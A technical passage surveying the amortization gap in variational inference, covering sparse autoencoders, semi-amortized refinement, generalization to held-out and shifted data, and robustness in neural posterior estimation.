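Much of the recent work on the amortization gap concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to break a neural network's activations into features that people can interpret. An SAE's decoder is a dictionary with one direction for each feature, and it usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions. The encoder turns an activation into a sparse code, a list of feature strengths, nearly all of which are zero. Multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the results should approximately reproduce the activation.

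Finding the best sparse code for an activation is an optimization problem, which the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces with a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains how the amortization gap carries over to this setting. The encoder infers a sparse code instead of a posterior distribution, and the gap is zero only if the encoder returns an optimal code for every activation. Researchers therefore measure the gap through reconstruction error or the accuracy of the code, so their figures cannot be compared with the gaps reported for VAEs, which are measured in nats.

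A standard SAE encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinearity, such as setting negative values to zero. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse code exactly, even when a better algorithm could.

They assume that there are N features, that the activation has M dimensions with M less than N, and that at least two features can be active together. Before the nonlinearity, the encoder's linear step must output the right strength for each active feature and zero or less for every inactive one. They compare a code in which only feature 1 is active, another in which only feature 2 is active, and the sum of the two. Because the step is linear, its output for the sum equals the sum of its outputs for the two separate codes. Feature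 1's strength can therefore be right for the sum only if feature 2 contributes exactly zero to it. The same applies to every pair, so the linear step would have to keep all N features separate, which is impossible because the activation has only M dimensions.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible code, so it does not give the size of the gap on typical data. It also does not apply to encoders with more layers. O'Neill and colleagues tested such encoders on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features at a time. They trained the encoders on the true codes and measured the average correlation between the output and those codes. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder. With 1,000 features and 200 dimensions, the difference was slightly larger.

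They also trained SAEs on activations from GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder reduced the normalized reconstruction error from 0.061 to 0.055 and the average number of active features from 36 to 31. Each SAE learned its own dictionary, so the improvement may not come from the encoder alone. A method that optimized each code separately had an error of 0.070, worse than both encoders. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not tuned this method for an experiment of this size, so its error cannot be used as an estimate of the per-instance optimum.

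A cleaner test keeps the dictionary and replaces only the encoder. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) did this with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks the feature that best matches what is left of the activation, refits the strengths of all the features chosen so far, and subtracts the resulting reconstruction from the activation. It gave better reconstructions than the trained encoder. The improvement is only a lower bound on the gap, because finding the optimal code is NP-hard and the algorithm can miss it. The paper's main purpose was to save storage with dictionaries made up mostly of zeros. When these had as many learned values as ordinary dense dictionaries, amortization in the encoder accounted for part of the remaining difference in quality.

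Better reconstruction does not guarantee that the features are right. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tested SAEs on new combinations of known features in synthetic data. The SAEs did poorly at every training-set size, number of features and level of sparsity tested. Replacing the encoder with a separate optimization for each activation did not solve the problem when the SAE's dictionary was kept, because many of the dictionary's directions were badly wrong. With the true dictionary, the same optimization recovered the features almost perfectly.

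The synthetic results of O'Neill and colleagues fit this account. Optimizing each code separately was the most accurate method when they supplied the true dictionary, but it was only about as accurate as the encoder when the SAE had to learn the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the SAE's code with the true one, so their "amortisation gap" includes errors in the dictionary. The VAE definition would exclude those errors, since it compares the encoder with the best answer available for the same decoder. By that definition, much of the error in these SAEs is not an amortization gap, and a better encoder would not fix it.

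## When can the gap be closed, and at what cost?

The amortization gap closes only if one shared function returns the optimum for each observation. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, worked out which models allow this.

### Conditions for a perfect inference function

In a model where each of N observations x_n has its own hidden value z_n and all share global parameters θ, such as the weights of a decoder, factorized variational inference treats all these unknowns as independent and fits a separate distribution, or factor, to each z_n. Amortized inference instead uses one shared function f to map each x_n to the parameters of its factor. It can at best tie with separate fitting, and it does so when f gives the optimal factor for every x_n.

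A perfect f therefore has to exist, which means that equal observations always have the same optimal factor. It also has to belong to the class of functions that the program searches, such as neural networks of a given size. Whether a perfect f exists depends on the model, not on the size of the encoder. In the earlier example with two noise levels, no perfect f exists, because the same reading has one posterior at low noise and another at high noise.

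Margossian and Blei proved that a perfect function exists for every "simple hierarchical model", in which the joint distribution is p(θ) multiplied by p(z_n) p(x_n | z_n, θ) for each observation. In such a model, the optimal factor for z_n is proportional to

exp( E_q(θ)[log p(z_n) + log p(x_n | z_n, θ)] )

The other observations enter this formula only through q(θ), the approximate posterior over the global parameters, which is the same for every n, so equal observations have equal factors. VAEs have this structure, so the gaps that Cremer and colleagues measured come from limited encoders or imperfect training, and a better encoder could in principle remove them. The theorem's converse is that, for any other pattern of dependence between the variables, at least some models have a gap that no function of x_n alone can close.

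In one simple hierarchical model, θ has a flat prior, z_n is drawn from N(0, 1), and x_n from N(θ + τz_n, σ²), with τ and σ known. The optimal factor for z_n has the mean

τ(x_n − x̄) / (σ² + τ²)

where x̄ is the average of all the observations, and its variance is the same for every n. The posterior of z_n depends on the whole dataset, but x̄ is a constant once the data are fixed. The function f then needs only a slope, an intercept and a variance, whatever the number of observations. Separate factors for 10,000 observations need 20,000 numbers. On simulated data of that size, a linear f reached the same ELBO as separate factors in about a tenth as many iterations.

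Margossian and Blei also fitted a neural-network decoder to 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images. An inference network with two hidden layers of at least 64 units reached the same ELBO as fitting a separate factor for each image, and reached a comparable reconstruction error two to three times faster. This doesn't necessarily contradict the gap of 4.2 nats that Cremer and colleagues found on the same dataset with wider layers, because that gap is relative to a fixed decoder, whereas Margossian and Blei compared complete training runs that each fitted their own decoder. They say they cannot guarantee that any of the runs converged. Their result shows that amortized training can match the ELBO of separate training in the same number of steps, but optimizing each image's factor separately with the final decoder might still have improved on the network's output.

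### Sequences and wider inputs

Sometimes giving the encoder more input is enough to close the gap. In what Margossian and Blei call a saw time series, each latent variable z_n depends on the previous observation x_{n−1}, and x_n depends on z_n. Two equal values of x_n can then have different optimal factors if different observations came before them, but a function of the pair (x_{n−1}, x_n) can give the optimal factor for every observation. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, a network that received both values closed the gap with four units per hidden layer, while one that received only x_n did not close it even with 20.

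A hidden Markov model has no such fix. Each hidden state z_n depends on z_{n−1}, so every observation carries some information about every state, and its influence differs from state to state. Suppose the chain starts at 0, each step adds noise from N(0, 1), and each observation equals the current state plus noise from N(0, 1). Suppose also that every observation in a long sequence equals 1. The optimal means for the first four states after the start are 0.62, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.98, because the known start pulls the early states toward 0. Since the observations are all the same, a function of a fixed window of them returns the same mean for every state, so it cannot match these optimal means.

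Margossian and Blei's published version of this example puts a flat prior on the starting value, and they report that the means differ. With that prior, however, the chain can start at 1 and stay there, fitting every observation perfectly, so the means are all 1. The example works if the starting value is held fixed instead.

A gap that no window can close may still be very small. Using a mean of 1 for only the first state would leave a gap of 0.22 nats, but using it for only the fourth would leave a gap of less than 0.001 nats.

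### Pooling in neural processes

A different summary of the data can reduce the gap in the neural processes that Young analyzes. These approximate a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown function from n measured points and gives a variance for each prediction. The exact Gaussian process calculation takes time proportional to n³, while a neural process takes time proportional to n. But a neural process averages d features over the points, and this mean pooling loses the squared features that determine the exact posterior variance.

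With one feature w(x), a standard normal prior and noise variance σ², that variance is

1 / (1 + [w(x₁)² + … + w(x_n)²] / σ²)

In Young's example, the feature is proportional to cos(πx) for x between 0 and 1. The features of measurements at 0.10 and 0.90 average to zero, as do those at 0.45 and 0.55. The posterior variance is 0.30 for the first pair and 0.94 for the second, because the feature is nearly zero around the middle and measurements there provide little information. The network has to give both pairs the same answer. If it uses an average variance, its average gap over the two pairs is 0.10 nats.

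As the number of points n grows, the average square approaches its expected value, so the network can use the expected value in place of the average. The resulting error shrinks like 1/√n. Because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small error, the gap shrinks like 1/n.

Second-order pooling averages the products of every pair of the d features, including each feature with itself. This gives d(d+1)/2 numbers, as many as the posterior covariance matrix has distinct entries, and reduces the gap to order 1/n². Young compared the two methods numerically with three features.

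| Points (n) | Gap with mean pooling (nats) | Gap with second-order pooling (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0389 | 0.0240 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.0082 | 0.0016 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.0052 | 0.00053 | 9.9 |
| 500 | 0.0014 | 0.000028 | 49.5 |

The fitted rates were n^−0.81 for mean pooling and n^−1.75 for second-order pooling, both somewhat slower than the theory predicts. They come from an idealized encoder with fixed features, where a linear regression predicted the posterior covariance from each summary. The second-order summary determines that covariance exactly, so the remaining gap probably comes from the linear fit.

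The benefit also depends on the number of features. With 50 points and eight features, both methods had a gap of about 0.0017 nats, because the later features hardly affect the posterior for the smooth functions that Young used. Second-order pooling also needs a much larger summary when there are many features. With 64 features, the summary has 2,080 numbers instead of 64.

Young identifies two other sources of error. The first is using a limited number of features, d. This error falls very quickly as d grows if the functions are smooth, and more slowly if they are rough. The second is "label contamination", which occurs because a neural process mixes measurement locations and values in its features, so its predictive variance changes with the values. In a Gaussian process, the predictive variance depends on the locations but not on the values. Young trained a neural process and drew new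 values at the same locations many times. As the number of points increased from 5 to 1,000, the part of the resulting variation from measurement noise fell from 0.015 to 0.0008, but the part from the underlying function stayed near 0.21.

More data therefore won't remove this error. Young recommends computing the variance from the locations alone, at least when all the data come from one known Gaussian process. When the tasks vary, the values may help identify the kind of task.

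### Refining the encoder's answer

We can refine the encoder's output for each observation x instead of building a better encoder. Let the approximate posterior have parameters λ, such as its means and standard deviations. Refinement starts from the encoder's output λ₀ and runs K steps of the gradient search used in ordinary variational inference. Each step moves λ a little in the direction that raises the ELBO for x, and the result is λ_K.

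For the reading of 10 at low noise in the earlier example, the encoder's mean was 5, the posterior was N(7.5, 0.25), and the error in the mean lowered the ELBO by 12.5 nats. The slope of the ELBO with respect to the mean m is 4(7.5 − m), so with a step size of 0.1, each step covers 40% of the remaining distance. The mean moves from 5 to 6, then to 6.6 and 6.96. The loss from the error in the mean falls to 4.5 nats after one step and to 0.08 after five. Refinement uses the noise level, which the encoder never received, because computing the ELBO requires it.

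If refinement is also part of training, the decoder learns from the refined answer λ_K. The encoder can learn in two ways. Training around the steps treats refinement as a separate procedure, and the encoder learns either from the ELBO at λ₀ or by moving its output closer to λ_K. Training through the steps computes how a change in the encoder's weights would change the ELBO at λ_K, and adjusts the weights to raise it.

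In 2018, Kim, Wiseman and colleagues, in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, trained through the steps. Write L for the negative ELBO and H for its matrix of second derivatives with respect to λ. For a single step of size α, the chain rule gives

dL/dλ₀ = (I − αH) dL/dλ₁

The matrix H can be very large, but the calculation needs only its product with one vector. Kim and colleagues estimated this product by comparing gradients at two nearby points, which saved memory. In the example above, I − αH is 0.6 for the mean, so moving the encoder's mean by 1 moves the refined mean by 0.6 after one step and by 0.08 after five. Training through the steps therefore puts little weight on errors that refinement removes quickly and more on those it removes slowly.

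### What refinement gains

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic sequences with a known decoder, so only better inference could improve the result. The estimated negative log-likelihood was 19.63, and the encoder alone gave a bound of 21.77. Adding 20 refinement steps and training the encoder through them lowered the bound to 20.13, which removed about three quarters of the inference loss. Starting the search from random values instead gave 22.33 after 20 steps, worse than the encoder without refinement.

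They then trained models on text from Yahoo, with a decoder powerful enough to predict the words without using z. A VAE with such a decoder often suffers from "posterior collapse", in which the approximate posterior nearly matches the prior and z carries almost no information about the text. The table gives the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the prior, which is near zero after a collapse, and the perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the words better. The perplexities of the models with a z are upper bounds.

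| Method | KL to the prior | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without z | – | 61.6 |
| VAE | 0.01 | 62.5 |
| Search from random values, 40 steps | 1.01 | 62.2 |
| 20 steps, encoder trained on the ELBO at λ₀ | 7.80 | 62.7 |
| 20 steps, encoder trained to match λ₂₀ | 7.81 | 62.3 |
| 20 steps, trained through the steps | 7.19 | 60.4 |

All three versions of refinement prevented the collapse, but only the version that backpropagates through the refinement steps did better than the language model without the latent variable z. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, this version lowered the bound on the negative log-likelihood from 90.43 to 90.05 nats. Refinement without backpropagation through the steps achieved about two thirds of this improvement.

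Each refinement step needs a forward and a backward pass through the decoder, so compute grows in proportion to the number of steps, K, both in training and for each new observation. If a separate search takes 500 steps, 20 refinement steps use 4% as much compute, but they still take far longer than a single pass through the encoder. Training through the steps also requires second-derivative products, and Kim and colleagues had to limit the size of the gradients to keep training stable.

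### Reusing the intermediate steps

In *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019) trained without differentiating through the refinement steps, which is simpler. Each step draws a value z_i from the current distribution q_i and computes the ratio w_i = p(x, z_i)/q_i(z_i). Ordinary refinement updates the decoder with only the last ratio, while buffered refinement uses the logarithm of a weighted average of all the ratios. Like the importance-weighted bound, this is a lower bound on log p(x), but the draws come from a series of improving distributions, each of which depends on earlier draws.

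Updating the decoder with every z_i would take a backward pass for each. The program can instead update it with one z_i, picked with probability proportional to its weighted ratio, so that training is as fast as with ordinary refinement. The table gives estimated log-likelihoods on test images, in nats, averaged over four runs. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Training method | Omniglot | SVHN (grayscale) | Fashion-MNIST |
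|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | −89.8 | −2,202.9 | −1,733.9 |
| Importance-weighted bound, 10 draws | −89.0 | −2,148.7 | −1,705.3 |
| Ordinary refinement, 10 steps | −89.7 | −2,074.4 | −1,710.2 |
| Buffered refinement, 9 steps | −88.8 | −2,059.6 | −1,699.4 |

Training with ordinary refinement raised the log-likelihood on SVHN by 128 nats over the VAE. Refining the VAE encoder's outputs after training could not have produced most of this gain. When Shu and colleagues refined them for 500 steps, the ELBO came within about 0.1 nats of the estimated log-likelihood, leaving almost no inference loss to remove. The VAE's decoder was worse and hardly used z, with a KL divergence to the prior of only 0.4 nats, compared with 45 for the model trained with refinement. An amortization gap during training can therefore do lasting damage to the decoder, even if the final model has almost no gap.

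Buffered refinement did better still, although its lead of 15 nats on SVHN is not much larger than the standard deviation between runs of ordinary refinement, which was 10 nats. On Omniglot, its ELBO after 500 refinement steps was worse than that of ordinary refinement (−90.2 nats compared with −89.7), even though its log-likelihood was higher. Shu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned posteriors that a Gaussian cannot match well. Someone who needs an accurate Gaussian posterior would therefore be better served by ordinary refinement, even though buffered refinement produced a better model of the images.

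Refinement also mattered less on simple data. On Omniglot it had almost no effect on the ELBO after the warm-up, but on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST its effect grew during training.

### Learned updates and adaptive encoders

A network can also learn the refinement steps. In 2018, Marino, Yue and Mandt introduced an inference model that takes the current λ and the slope of the ELBO and outputs the next λ. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from single observations to whole learning tasks, each with its own training data. Its framework covers language models that learn from examples in a prompt, learned optimizers, and methods that, like semi-amortized autoencoders, learn a good starting point for gradient descent.

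Mittal and colleagues argue that most such methods cannot use large datasets because they can process only a limited amount of task data at once. Their alternative reads the data in small batches. At each step, a learned function takes the current solution and a new batch, or the gradients computed from that batch, and outputs a better solution. Computation grows with the number of steps, but no single pass has to process the whole dataset. Their method aims to reduce prediction error on a task, so it does not directly reduce the gap of a VAE encoder.

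Pollastro and colleagues avoid repeated steps. They freeze the weights φ of a trained encoder and add a second network, called a hypernetwork, that takes the observation x and outputs a change h(x) to those weights. The encoder then processes x with the weights φ + h(x). If the hypernetwork outputs zero for every x, the result is the original encoder, so the best ELBO the combined system can reach is at least as high as the original encoder's. Pollastro and colleagues point out that training is not guaranteed to find an improvement.

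The paper reports more accurate posteriors on synthetic data and higher ELBOs on held-out images from Omniglot, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The image gains were statistically significant over repeated runs. On the synthetic data, the method also matched ordinary encoders with substantially more parameters. Its main drawback is that it needs an additional network, which generates the weight changes in blocks so that this network doesn't have to be as large as the encoder.

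The combined system is still one shared function of x. Unlike refinement, it cannot recover information missing from x, and it does not check its output against the ELBO.

### What refinement relies on

Refinement works because a program can use the decoder and the prior to compute the ELBO for a given observation. Any rise in the ELBO is an equal fall in the KL divergence to the posterior, so the program can check whether each step improves the approximation. If a step lowers the ELBO, the program can undo it and try a smaller one. The refined approximation therefore never has to be worse than the encoder's, apart from sampling noise.

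Margossian and Blei suggest checking for a gap by running a few steps of separate optimization after amortized training has converged. If the ELBO rises, the inference function may be too limited, or its training may have stopped at a poor local optimum.

Refinement cannot correct a decoder that models the data badly, or find an approximation outside the variational family. It also cannot be used when the model is a simulator that generates data without giving their probability. Reward models have a similar limitation, because there is no formula for the true quality of a response.

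## What happens to the gap on data the network was not trained on?

People train encoders to use them on new observations, but most of the gaps reported so far were measured on training images. New observations may come from the training distribution, come from a different one, or be chosen to make the network fail. The training objective gives less protection in each of these cases than in the one before.

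### Held-out data from the same distribution

The average ELBO of a VAE is usually lower on held-out images than on training images. Since the ELBO is log p(x) minus the inference gap, the difference has two parts:

training ELBO − held-out ELBO = [training log p(x) − held-out log p(x)] + [held-out inference gap − training inference gap]

The first bracket measures how much the decoder overfits. The second mostly measures how much the encoder does.

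Cremer and colleagues trained VAEs on 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images and tracked the gaps during training on 100 training and 100 validation images. They compared a standard model with models that had a flow, a larger decoder or a larger encoder. In all four, the approximation gap was about the same on both sets of images, so the posteriors of new images were about as easy to match as those of training images. The encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model.

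A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on training images but did not help on new ones. At the end of training, the model with the larger encoder and the model with the flow had similar log p(x) on validation images, but the ELBO was much lower with the larger encoder. Cremer and colleagues therefore suggest that a more expressive variational family, such as a flow, may be the better choice when fast inference on new data matters. This evidence comes from one dataset and few images.

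Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, also concluded that overfitting in VAEs usually comes mainly from amortized inference, and proposed a training objective to improve that inference. One of their applications is lossless compression, where a model can store an image in about −log₂ p(x) bits. A compressor that relies on the encoder's approximate posterior needs an extra 1.44 bits for each nat of the inference gap.

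Someone who only wants to evaluate the decoder can avoid the problem. Cremer and colleagues mention annealed importance sampling, separate optimization for each image, and retraining the encoder on the held-out images. Retraining is valid here, although training on test data would normally invalidate a test, because the decoder stays fixed and the ELBO cannot exceed log p(x) for any encoder, so retraining only tightens the bound. The result does not measure how well the original encoder would handle new images.

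### Restricting the encoder

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, deliberately limited the encoder. They start by writing the VAE objective as

average log p(x) − min over f of the average KL(f(x) ‖ p(z | x))

where f ranges over the functions that the encoder can represent. If f has to be smooth, meaning that similar images get similar outputs, the second term penalizes any decoder whose posteriors change abruptly between similar images. The restriction therefore regularizes both networks.

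Shu and colleagues' main method adds random noise to the encoder's input during training but still trains the encoder to output the posterior of the clean image. They derived that, for an input x, an encoder of unlimited capacity would then return the distribution with the lowest weighted average KL divergence to the posteriors of the training images, where images closer to x get more weight. Suppose two training images have the posteriors N(0, 0.25) and N(2, 0.25), and their weights for some input are 0.9 and 0.1. The encoder outputs N(0.2, 0.25). If that input is the first image, the gap on it is 0.08 nats. With very little noise, the encoder returns the posterior of the nearest training image, and with a lot of noise it returns the same distribution for every image.

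The table compares an ordinary VAE with a version in which half of the objective uses noisy inputs. Caltech is a set of object silhouettes. All values are in nats and come from test images.

| Dataset | log p(x), ordinary | log p(x), with noise | Inference gap, ordinary | Inference gap, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −86.9 | −86.5 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Omniglot | −110.3 | −109.3 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
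| Caltech | −109.1 | −108.6 | 28.9 | 23.4 |

The noise raised the log-likelihood on all three datasets and reduced the gap on two of them. Each model had its own decoder, so part of the reduction may come from posteriors that are easier to predict. A second method, which caps the size of the encoder's weights, reduced the gap on MNIST to 6.7 nats.

Enlarging the encoder had the opposite effect, increasing the test gap on MNIST from 8.5 to 11.3 nats and lowering the log-likelihood by 0.5. Cremer and colleagues had found that a larger encoder hurt inference on new images but not log p(x), and Shu and colleagues argue that this does not hold in general. Their partial explanation is that, for a fixed encoder, the best decoder of unlimited capacity turns each z into a weighted average of the training images, with more weight on images whose approximate posterior makes that z likely. A smoother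 encoder spreads the weight over more images, so the decoder memorizes them less.

These results don't show that small encoders are always better. The linear encoders that Cremer and colleagues tested did badly even on training images, and in nearly all of Shu and colleagues' tests, too much regularization made the model underfit. Both papers also used fairly small datasets. The right encoder capacity depends on how much training data there is, and restricting the encoder makes less sense when new training data are easy to get.

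### Gaps that remain with fresh simulations

Training data are often easy to generate in simulation-based inference, where scientists have a program that simulates data x from parameters θ but cannot compute the probability of the data. In neural posterior estimation, they draw θ from the prior, simulate x, and train a network q(θ | x) to give high probability to the θ that produced x. θ plays the role of z in a VAE.

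Even so, such networks can do badly on new simulations from the training distribution. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, trace one cause to the way training proceeds. A summary network first compresses x into a vector s(x), and an inference network turns s(x) into a posterior. If the inference network were perfect, the remaining loss would be the average of

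KL(p(θ | x) ‖ p(θ | s(x)))

which is zero only if the summary keeps everything that x reveals about θ.

If part of the summary carries no information early in training, the inference network learns to ignore that part and falls back on the prior for some of the parameters. The summary network then gets almost no training signal to make that part informative, so training can stay in this state for a long time. Olischläger and colleagues added a loss that trains some of the summary values to predict the parameters directly, which improved accuracy when simulations were scarce and sped up training when they were plentiful.

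They also warn against relying on calibration to find such failures. A network is calibrated if, for example, its 95% intervals contain the true parameter 95% of the time. A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior can pass this test, because the prior is perfectly calibrated over parameters drawn from it.

### Data from a different distribution

The loss in neural posterior estimation is, up to a constant, the average of KL(p(θ | s) ‖ q(θ | s)) over simulated summaries s. A summary that the simulator never produces has no weight in this average. Two networks with the same training loss can therefore give completely different answers for such a summary, since only the architecture, the initial weights and the fit to other summaries determine their outputs. Rare summaries have very little weight, so the loss barely constrains the network's answers for them either, as with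 the reading of 10 in the example with two noise levels.

Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, derived a bound on the gap at one observed summary s_y. They define the gap as the network's expected loss at s_y minus the lowest loss that any setting of its weights could reach there. Let d(s) be the distance from a simulated summary s to s_y, and let w(s) be the weight that training gives to that simulation, which is 1 in ordinary training. Then

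gap at s_y ≤ 4C₁ E[w(s) d(s)] + 2C₂ √E[w(s) d(s)²] + 2C₃ E[w(s) d(s)^κ]

where the averages run over the training simulations. C₁ depends on how quickly the network's log-probabilities change with s, C₂ on how the parameters vary with the summaries across the training data, and C₃ and κ on how smoothly the exact posterior changes with s. The bound applies to the weights that minimize the expected loss, so it leaves out errors from incomplete training. It also assumes that κ is greater than 1, which is a demanding condition. If the posterior density changed by at most a multiple of distance^κ between every pair of summaries, it could not depend on the summary at all.

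The bound is most useful as a guide to choosing training data. All three terms shrink when training puts more weight on simulations near s_y. Suppose there is one summary, and its simulated values follow N(0, 1). If the observed value is 0, the average distance from it is 0.80. Keeping only simulations within 0.5 reduces the average to 0.24 and leaves about 7,700 of 20,000 simulations. If the observed value is 5, the average distance is 5, and the chance that any of the 20,000 simulations falls within 0.5 is about 7%, so there are usually no nearby simulations to reweight.

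For this reason, Kelly and colleagues split the gap into an estimation error, which the bound covers, and an extrapolation error for observations outside the simulator's range, which it doesn't. Reweighting with weights that depend only on s leaves the correct posterior for each s unchanged. However, it adapts the network to one observation, so a different dataset needs new weights and new training, which gives up much of what amortization saves.

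### An experiment with impossible data

Kelly and colleagues tested their method on a model in which 200 positive values follow a Weibull distribution with an unknown shape k. The network received the mean, the variance and the minimum of the values. Small values of k produce extreme data, so the simulated variances spanned many orders of magnitude. In the "observed" datasets, 5% of the values came from a normal distribution centered at −1, so the minimum was negative, which the Weibull model cannot produce.

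They combined reweighting with an existing robust method, which treats the observed summaries as corrupted versions of summaries the simulator could produce. The robust method samples plausible uncorrupted summaries and gives those to the network. The table shows results over 100 datasets, with 20,000 simulations for each. The target is k ≈ 0.79, the value that best matches the mean and the variance. Ranges cover two ways of choosing the weights.

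| Method | Root-mean-square error in k | 95% intervals that contain the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.01 | 0% |
| Robust method only | 5.29 | 30% |
| Reweighting only | 0.40–0.46 | 17–19% |
| Both | 0.07–0.09 | 85–98% |

Neither remedy worked alone. With reweighting only, the network still had to extrapolate to a negative minimum. The robust method avoided that but relied on a network whose training data included the extreme simulations.

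In another experiment, the data were time series with a constant drift that the model left out. The true noise level was 0.1, and its prior was uniform between 0 and 1. The ordinary network's 95% intervals contained the true value every time, but its estimates had a bias of 0.40 and a root-mean-square error of 0.49. Draws from the prior would have the same bias and error, since their mean is 0.5 and √(0.4² + 1/12) = 0.49, so the network had apparently learned nothing about the noise level. With both remedies, the error was at most 0.02.

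### A wrong model or a wrong approximation

The amortization gap excludes errors in the model itself, but the two are hard to separate in the Weibull experiment. No value of k can produce a negative minimum, so there is no exact posterior to compare the network's output with.

More often the exact posterior exists but is misleading. Suppose 100 measurements follow N(μ, 1), the prior for μ is N(0, 1), and someone enters one measurement 1,000 too high. The posterior mean moves by 1,000/101 = 9.9, which is about 100 posterior standard deviations. The posterior mean given by a network with no amortization gap would move just as far.

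*Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) compared an inference network with the exact posterior for the mean of a normal distribution. Both responded to outliers in nearly the same way and broke down at the same share of bad data. The network had approximated the posterior well, and the failure came from the model, which does not account for outliers.

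That paper's remedy was to add outliers to the simulated training data. This effectively changes the model, so the network learns the posterior for data that sometimes contain errors. As the network became more robust, its estimates became less precise.

*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) instead aims to improve the approximation without changing the model. Its self-consistency losses build on Bayes' rule, which implies that if q is the exact posterior, then

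log p(θ) + log p(x | θ) − log q(θ | x)

equals log p(x) for every θ. A program can compute this expression for several values of θ and train the network to reduce the differences between them. It doesn't need to know the true θ, so real observations can serve as training data, including ones unlike the simulations. It does need p(x | θ) or an approximation to it. The target is still the ordinary posterior, so in the example of the mistyped measurement, this training would teach the network to move by the same 9.9.

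Other methods train the summary network so that real data produce summaries like those of simulated data. Olischläger and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Elsemüller and others that this training changes the target from the exact posterior to a posterior for adjusted data. Running a slower method, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, on some of the shifted observations can therefore help in choosing a remedy. If its posteriors match the network's, better amortization will not help.

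### Poor answers that are still useful starting points

A network's prediction on shifted data can be inaccurate and still be a good starting point for a search. Yamaguti (2026) tested this on fractals in *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps*. A few maps that each shrink and move the plane generate a fractal when applied repeatedly. The network predicts four such maps from an image of the fractal, and gradient steps can then improve them by reducing the difference between the fractal they generate and the image. Because the network predicts a single set of maps instead of a posterior, the errors below are distances between fractals. One pixel is 0.023 wide.

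On images like those in training, the average error was 0.055 for the network alone and 0.026 after 30 refinement steps. Searching from four random starting points and keeping the best result gave an error of 0.077 in the same time. Even after 1,000 steps, the search from random points had a larger error than the refined predictions (0.028 compared with 0.020). Starting from the network's predictions therefore led to better solutions and reached them faster.

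Yamaguti then changed the fractals in four ways.

| Change | Network alone | Network + 30 steps | Random start, equal time | Random start, double time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractals more spread out | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.069 |
| Some maps are mirror images | 0.061 | 0.032 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Different point densities | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.079 | 0.058 |
| Maps shrink the plane less | 0.127 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.035 |

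Refined predictions beat the random search under the first three changes, even when the random search had twice as much time. In the last row, the fractals have a different geometry and fill more of the plane. For these fractals, starting from the network's prediction gave no clear advantage in equal time, and the random search did better with twice the time.

Removing the blur from the images, a seemingly minor change, did more damage. All training images had the same amount of blur. Without it, the network's error rose to 0.203 and was still 0.117 after 30 steps, whereas random starts reached 0.072. Random starts did about as well as on blurred images, so the network's error rose because the input was unfamiliar, not because the problem was harder. The network also did poorly on images with half the usual blur, but blurring them further before inference reduced the refined error from 0.076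 to 0.031.

Adding unfamiliar cases to the training data did not always help. When Yamaguti included mirror-image maps in training, the network predicted them about as often as it should but reconstructed those fractals less accurately. Several sets of maps can produce nearly the same fractal, so a single prediction averages over them, and including mirror images added more sets to that average.

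The most accurate initial predictions were not the best starting points for refinement. Over 1,000 steps, the error fell from 0.034 to 0.030 for a network trained directly to reproduce the image, and from 0.055 to 0.019 for the main network, which learned to match the true maps.

### Inputs chosen to cause errors

An attacker can do more damage than an accidental shift of the same size, because a network's gradients show which small changes to an input would alter its output most. Suppose an encoder's output has a standard deviation of 0.05 and a mean that is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of 0.02 or −0.02. Changing every pixel by 0.01, up or down at random, typically moves the mean by 0.0056. If an attacker instead raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, the mean moves by 0.157, or about three standard deviations. The KL divergence between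 the old and new outputs is 0.006 nats for the random change and 4.9 nats for the attack.

Such a jump counts as amortization error only if the exact posterior does not make the same jump. *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) gives conditions under which the exact posterior changes continuously with the observations, so a small enough change in the data has only a small effect. But continuity alone does not determine how small the change must be. For example, if an instrument has a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and the prior is N(0, 1), a shift of 0.05 in the reading moves the exact posterior mean by about five posterior standard deviations. Testing an attack therefore requires computing a reference posterior for both the original and altered inputs.

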